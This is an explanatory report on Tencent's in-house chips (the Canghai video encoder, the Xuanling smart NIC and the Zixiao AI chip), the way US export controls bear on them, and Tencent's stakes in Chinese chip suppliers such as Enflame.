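Tencent began developing Canghai in early 2019 and announced mass production on 17 April 2023, a little over a year after the chip first powered on. By Tencent's count, the number in use grew from tens of thousands at that point to more than 100,000 by late May 2026 (AASTOCKS, *TENCENT In-house Canghai V2 Chip Enters Mass Production Cycle*, 2026). StreamingMeme's *Tencent’s Canghai V2 chip enters mass production* (2026) lists its uses as live streaming, video on demand, 4K transcoding and cloud gaming, in which a server runs the game and streams the video to the player. For cloud gaming, Tencent puts Canghai on a card named Yaochi that works alongside GPUs from various makers.

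The second generation, Canghai V2, adds H.266. An FPGA prototype took first place on all four measures at 30, 60 and 120 fps in the contest results that MSU (2024) published that August. Tencent reported savings of 47.8%, 37.7% and 34.6% over leading H.265 hardware at those three frame rates. None of the rivals used H.266, so part of the lead came from the standard.

Tencent Tech says V2 compresses over 10% better than V1 in H.265 and over 30% better in H.266. If these figures mean fewer bits, a video that takes 100 megabytes on V1 would take about 90 on V2 in H.265 and 70 in H.266. Switching standards would then account for about 20 of the 30 megabytes saved, but viewers only benefit from that saving if their devices can play H.266.

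In May 2026, Tencent said Canghai had come first at every speed from 30 to 240 fps in the latest contest of 41 encoders. MSU (2026) lists V2 only up to 120 fps, so any win at 240 fps must belong to V1. V1 was the best fixed chip at all four speeds, but ByteDance's chip, the 2024 leader among fixed chips, was absent. V2 won the FPGA category, where it was the only entrant. MSU has still not published a test of the finished V2 chip.

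That chip also contains a CPU, a GPU and image-processing circuits that can sharpen a picture or remove noise. For cloud gaming, the GPU can draw a frame and leave it in memory that it shares with the encoder. A separate graphics card would have to copy each frame to the encoder's memory, which amounts to about 500 megabytes per second for a 1080p game at 60 fps with four bytes per pixel. Tencent says V2 also roughly doubles V1's throughput. V2 had powered on by late May 2026, and Tencent then planned to bring it into full service in the second half of the year. In September, Zhao still described that as a plan.

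### How Xuanling relieves a server's main processor

Xuanling does a less visible job. A cloud company divides a physical server into virtual machines and rents them to different customers. Each virtual machine seems to have its own network card and disk, but software on the server's CPU usually imitates both. When a customer's program sends data, this software checks the security rules, finds the physical server that should receive it, and adds that server's address. The disk is often in another machine, so saving a file also creates network traffic.

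This work grows with network speed. Intel's *借力英特尔数据中心技术，中国移动自主研发硬件加速卡 Hypercard* (2022) describes how China Mobile's data centres were moving from 10-gigabit network ports to 25 and then 100 gigabits or more. A full 100-gigabit connection carries about 8.3 million 1,500-byte packets per second. If the software needs 1,000 processor cycles per packet, that takes nearly three cores running at 3 gigahertz. Packets a tenth as large would need almost 28 cores.

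An ordinary network card sends and receives packets and handles a few simple tasks such as checking for transmission errors. A smart NIC (network interface card) has enough processing power to take over the rest of the work. It appears to the virtual machine as a network card and a disk, reads outgoing data directly from the server's memory, applies the rules and sends the packets. Larger versions with general-purpose cores are often called data processing units (DPUs). 天翼云 (2022), China Telecom's cloud business, reported that its first DPU could forward 40 million packets and handle 600,000 storage operations per second. At 1,000 cycles per packet, the forwarding alone would otherwise occupy more than 13 CPU cores.

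Tencent built Xuanling for virtual machines, containers (isolated programs that share one operating system) and bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole. A smart NIC is especially useful for bare-metal servers because the customer controls the CPU and the cloud company can't easily run its own software there.

Tencent's claim of "zero" host-processor use means that its virtualisation, network and storage software no longer runs on the main CPU. The customer's operating system still handles its side of each connection. Tencent can rent out the cores its software used to occupy. If that software had taken up 6 of 64 cores, moving it to the smart NIC would increase the number of rentable cores from 58 to 64, or by about 10%. The smart NIC's price and electricity use would offset some of that gain.

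The claim of "up to four times" the performance is harder to interpret. In 2021 Tencent compared Xuanling with industry products, but in 2023 it gave no baseline. It hasn't said whether the figure refers to packets per second, storage operations, delay or something else. Customers would usually notice a much smaller improvement. If a program spends 20% of its time waiting for the network and that part becomes four times as fast, the whole program speeds up by only 18%.

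### Is Xuanling in use?

Tencent had working smart NICs before Xuanling. Tencent Architect's *From Zero to Chip* describes an FPGA-based card, Shuishan, followed by Yinshan, a production card with two 100-gigabit ports. It calls Xuanling an upcoming fixed chip with 7-nanometre circuits. (The same account helps with the puzzle of Tencent's first AI chip, from 2020. It was named Penglai, like the lab, and Zixiao was the next generation.)

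There is little public evidence that Xuanling went into wide use. *Tencent says its self-developed video transcoding chip enters mass production*, by Ye of Reuters, quotes Tencent's April 2023 statement that "several chips have entered the market at scale", which may or may not include Xuanling. Tencent gave a number for Canghai and said Zixiao was handling internal work, but said only that Xuanling was helping to build its next generation of network infrastructure, which could mean anything from a trial to a full rollout.

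In September 2026, 赵 still listed Xuanling among Tencent's three chip lines, but did not give a mass-production date or a number of chips, or name a service that uses it. Tencent is also the main customer of a DPU company it holds a stake in, so it was clearly not relying on Xuanling alone. Tencent has publicised Canghai's production milestones twice, so it would be odd to stay silent about a similar success with Xuanling, though it could have installed many of the chips without announcing it because customers don't see network chips.

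## Who makes the chips and how US export controls affect Tencent's choices

Tencent has not publicly named the foundry that makes Zixiao, Canghai or Xuanling. Its spokesperson declined to do so in 2021, and 赵's September 2026 commentary on all three product lines doesn't name one either. The only clue is that Tencent Architect described Xuanling as a 7-nanometre chip while it was still in preparation. This figure is the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology (lower numbers mean smaller, denser transistors). It narrows the list of possible foundries but doesn't identify one, since TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea both offered 7-nanometre production in 2021, and SMIC in China has also made chips of that class. There is no comparable public figure for Zixiao or Canghai.

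US export controls affect a chip differently depending on where it is made, which process node it uses and where it is packaged.

### How US rules reach a Chinese design

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can restrict certain foreign-made chips that have never been in the United States. Its foreign direct product rule covers these chips if they were made with American technology or equipment, which nearly all advanced factories use. The version of the rule for AI chips still applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

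BIS first restricted sales of finished AI chips to China in October 2022. It widened the limits a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Both rules use a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. The 2023 rule brought both chips under control by dropping the connection test, and added limits on performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the comparison table in Enflame's April filing. This gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400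 at which a lower tier of limits begins for a chip of its size.

BIS required licences for the H20 anyway in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026, it switched from presumed refusal to case-by-case review of applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, in a rule that also covered chipmaking equipment. The controls apply to memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. Each HBM2e stack in the A100 provides about 400 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 3.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, well over the limit. If the memory shares a package with a processor, BIS applies the processor rules instead.

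The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on foundry work in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies now have to presume that any logic chip (one that calculates instead of storing data) made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

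Since 19 November 2026, designers in places where advanced chips need a licence have had fewer options under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that where the designer's ultimate parent company is headquartered can also count. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

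### Applying the rules to Zixiao

Tencent had working samples of the original Zixiao 11 months before the first of these rules, and was using the chip internally by April 2023, when HBM2e was not yet subject to export controls. If Tencent made or stocked enough chips in those years, the later rules did not affect that supply. They would affect a new production run, because Zixiao needs both HBM2e and 2.5D packaging.

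If a foreign foundry makes the processor and a foreign company packages it with the memory, the HBM never enters China as a separate part, but the finished chip has to meet the rules for processors. Zixiao's score under those rules is unknown, and Tencent's claim that it doubled the performance of an unnamed rival doesn't help much. A chip with twice the performance of an Nvidia P4 would score about 350, far below any limit, while one with twice the performance of an A100 would score almost 10,000.

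The transistor count is equally uncertain. The P4 has 7.2 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion. At the A100's density, a chip would reach the 30 billion limit at about 457 square millimetres, so Zixiao could plausibly be on either side. Even a small Zixiao might now be a problem for a foreign foundry, since Tencent's headquarters are in Shenzhen. If the foundry couldn't overcome the presumption, it would need a licence however low the chip's real score was. (A node older than 16 nanometres would normally avoid the presumption.)

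If the chip is packaged in China, the HBM has to be shipped there separately and needs a licence whatever the processor's node. Tencent would have to rely on existing stock or a Chinese memory maker. Using a Chinese foundry would reduce Tencent's exposure to the rules for foreign foundries, but US limits on equipment make it harder for Chinese foundries to expand advanced production.

These questions matter more for Zixiao 2.0, which 赵 says Tencent presented in July 2026, after the memory and foundry rules took effect. If Tencent really is deploying it in large numbers, it presumably has a Chinese supply chain, a large stock of parts or a design that stays within the limits, but it hasn't said which.

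### From Nvidia stockpiles to Chinese chips

The limits on finished chips have affected Tencent more visibly. On its November 2023 earnings call, weeks after BIS tightened them, president Martin Lau said Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough to develop Hunyuan for at least a couple more generations. In May 2025, after the US had restricted the H20, he said the company still had enough high-end chips to train models for a few more generations. He also pointed to software that would make inference more efficient, since doubling the requests a GPU can serve is as useful as buying a second one.

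Tencent was also preparing its software for other suppliers' chips. In September 2025, Qiu Yuepeng said the company had "fully adapted to mainstream domestic chips", the South China Morning Post reported. Yicai Global's *Tencent Cloud Is Now Fully Compatible With All Major China-Made Chips* (2025) explains that Tencent's cloud platform combines different kinds of chips and gives each the tasks it does best. Tencent could claim this compatibility without having bought many of the chips.

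Tencent executives made a firmer commitment on the earnings call of 13 May 2026. They said that more Chinese chips would come into use in the second half of the year, and that Tencent Cloud didn't have enough GPUs to fully meet outside demand, according to 南方都市报.

Tencent's capital expenditure rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). That was 39% of revenue. The growth rate implies that Tencent spent about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025. Some of the increase reflects high equipment prices, which Lau expected to last through 2027.

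On the 18 November call, Lau said the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing available to Chinese companies, whether they rented or built it overseas. Renting had let them use chips that Nvidia couldn't freely sell them at home. A new US rule that took effect the next day is meant to prevent this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

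Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million at one site or several linked sites. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, less than 1% of the 128,000 GPUs that Tencent's training network can connect. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

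Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. The data-centre rule exempts commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies. Tencent could therefore probably still rent foreign capacity to choose which videos or ads to show, but not to train a large Hunyuan model.

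Lau expected the restrictions to slow training but not inference, which he said Chinese suppliers could fully support. He thought all Chinese AI companies would depend on Chinese chips in the long run. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) likewise reports his view that the US embargo slows AI down until the domestic supply chain catches up.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than the company had thought possible a year earlier, particularly with efficient models such as its own Hy4 flash. He had not yet seen the supply restrictions hurt the cloud business, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026). But he spoke the evening before the new rule took effect, so his remarks are little evidence of its effects. Neither 郑 nor Yicai Global reports which Chinese chips he meant or mentions Zixiao.

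### Tang's argument about capacity

Tang Daosheng argued in June 2026 that designing another chip in-house during a shortage doesn't create the factory capacity to make it. He said he dealt with many chip companies and believed none had enough capacity to meet demand, 南方都市报 reported. He also thought they would welcome a customer as prominent as Tencent to showcase their products.

Suppose the foundries available to Chinese AI companies can process 1,000 wafers a month, and customers have booked them all. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a foundry makes many chips at once.) Tencent can then get wafers for a new design only if another chip designer gets fewer, and that designer may be one of Tencent's own suppliers.

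Enflame's filing supports Tang on the shortage. It says wafer capacity is tight, delivery times are lengthening, and AI chip designers have to pay deposits to reserve future production. It also says Chinese manufacturing still needs to improve its technology and its yield, the share of chips that work. Tencent's demand alone exceeded what most Chinese suppliers could deliver.

But Tencent needs computing power, not wafers as such:

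computing power = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

A better design can increase the last two terms, though Tang is right that it can't increase the number of wafers. As a made-up example, suppose a wafer yields 60 working general AI chips, and Tencent designs an inference chip that does the same work on two-thirds of the area. Tencent would get about 90 chips from the wafer, and so 50% more computing power. Smaller chips also tend to have better yields, which would increase the gain slightly.

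赵 cites ByteDance vice-president Yang Zhenyuan's view that an internet company should develop technology that depends on close knowledge of its own demand, and leave products that everyone needs in similar form to independent chip companies. On this view, Tencent has a better case for designing a chip tailored to its recommendation models or video services than for designing a network chip.

In-house design also gives a buyer bargaining power. If Tencent could make an equivalent card for 17,000 yuan, including the card's share of the design cost, a supplier asking 45,000 would risk losing the order. Tencent has much less bargaining power during a shortage, because the supplier can sell the card to someone else and Tencent may not be able to get its own made. An in-house design could still help it negotiate longer contracts, and would give it more bargaining power once manufacturing capacity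 catches up with demand.

### Suppliers that Tencent partly owns

Tencent backs outside chip developers, which gives it an option between making its own chips and buying from unrelated companies. When Tencent announced Zixiao and Xuanling in 2021, Caixin Global reported that Tencent had joined a 1.8 billion yuan funding round for Enflame earlier that year and was also backing Jaguar Microsystems (云豹智能), a year-old developer of data processors. Tencent was therefore funding outside companies in two of the fields where it was designing its own chips. DIGITIMES's *Tencent takes dual-track AI chip route with Canghai V2 and domestic partnerships* (2026) calls this combination of in-house chips and Chinese partners "dual-track".

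| | Enflame | 云豹智能 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI accelerators | DPUs |
| Tencent's stake | 20.26% | 19.78% |
| 2025 revenue | 990 million yuan | 370 million yuan |
| Tencent's share of revenue | more than 80% | 95.22% |
| 2025 net loss | 1.16 billion yuan | 1.19 billion yuan |

Enflame's revenue and loss come from its filing, and 南方都市报 takes the stake from Enflame's prospectus. The newspaper reports that Enflame's sales to Tencent and its affiliates exceeded 800 million yuan in 2025, which confirms the share of more than 80%. For Enflame's main inference card, the S60, the share was close to 97%. The figures for 云豹智能 come from 赵 alone, so they are less certain.

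Tencent's stakes give it influence over the suppliers without making it responsible for all of their costs. The two companies lost 2.35 billion yuan in 2025, and Tencent's share, in proportion to its holdings, was about 470 million. Tencent can also profit if the companies succeed. 赵 estimated that Tencent's Enflame shares would be worth over 10 billion yuan if Enflame went public at a valuation of 60 billion.

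The arrangement is riskier for Enflame. 赵 argues that Tencent helped define Enflame's products, which makes them hard to sell unchanged to anyone else. Enflame disagrees. It says its software supports nearly a thousand AI models and that adapting it for Tencent makes it easier to serve other customers. In April, one potential internet customer had placed a small test order and another was negotiating terms for volume purchases. These are encouraging signs, but judging by the 97% share, Enflame had yet to make substantial sales to other customers.

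云豹智能 may find it easier to diversify, because cloud companies need broadly similar network and storage functions. Its revenue suggests that Tencent spent roughly 350 million yuan in 2025 on this outside supplier, alongside its own Xuanling chip.

Neither investment prevents Tencent from buying elsewhere. 南方都市报 cites an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report that named Huawei and Cambricon as the main independent Chinese suppliers with orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Enflame acknowledged that a few other Chinese companies had entered Tencent's supply chain and considered this a reasonable precaution. It thought Tencent was unlikely to replace it on a large scale, partly because a new supplier has to pass tests of its hardware, compatibility with Tencent's models and performance in a working cluster.

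### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, which IDC estimates accounted for 16% and 7% of the AI cards that Chinese suppliers shipped in 2025. Enflame, the nearest equivalent for Tencent with a published figure, sold a quarter as many cards as T-Head. That figure excludes Zixiao, so Tencent's real position could be stronger. But Tencent reportedly hopes to have 100,000 in-house cards in use by the end of 2026, which would still be less than half of what T-Head shipped in 2025.

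All of these companies were still small next to Nvidia, which sold about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China that year, according to Enflame's filing.
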